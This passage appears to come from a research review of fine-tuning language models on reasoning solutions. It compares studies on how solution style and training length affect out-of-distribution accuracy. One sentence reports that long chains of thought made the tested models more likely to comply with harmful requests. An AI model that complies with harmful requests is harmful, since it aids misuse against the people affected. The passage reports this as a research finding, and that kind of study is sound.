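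Ren and colleagues did not measure mastery, but three of their datasets contain the same 20,480 problems with different solutions. A problem's pass rate does not depend on the reference solution, so it is the same in all three datasets. OOD accuracy on LiveCodeBench ranges from 20.4% to 55.1% across them. Pass rate cannot explain this difference, which comes from how the solutions were written. The solutions probably differ in their loss under the base model, so mastery measured by loss probably varied between the datasets.

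The gains vary by model and test. Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.9 on LiveCodeBench, and the 1.7B version gained little or got worse on every test. Training for too long can still reduce accuracy. With 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, the 14B model's accuracy fell on most OOD tests and on mathematics.

The two studies of training length partly agree. Jin and colleagues found the largest losses in instruction following, truthfulness and safety, and Ren and colleagues also found that long chains of thought made all three models they tested more likely to comply with harmful requests. The two studies' reasoning results differ, but Ren and colleagues' best results came from a larger and newer model.

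Both studies kept the training data fixed during each run, so selection can't explain the changes in OOD accuracy. These changes still complicate comparisons of mastery tiers at a single stopping point, because by then a model may have finished learning easy examples but still be in the early dip on hard ones. This may partly explain why long solutions needed more data before they helped in the one-pass experiments by Liu and colleagues. Testing each tier at several checkpoints would show whether the ranking changes.
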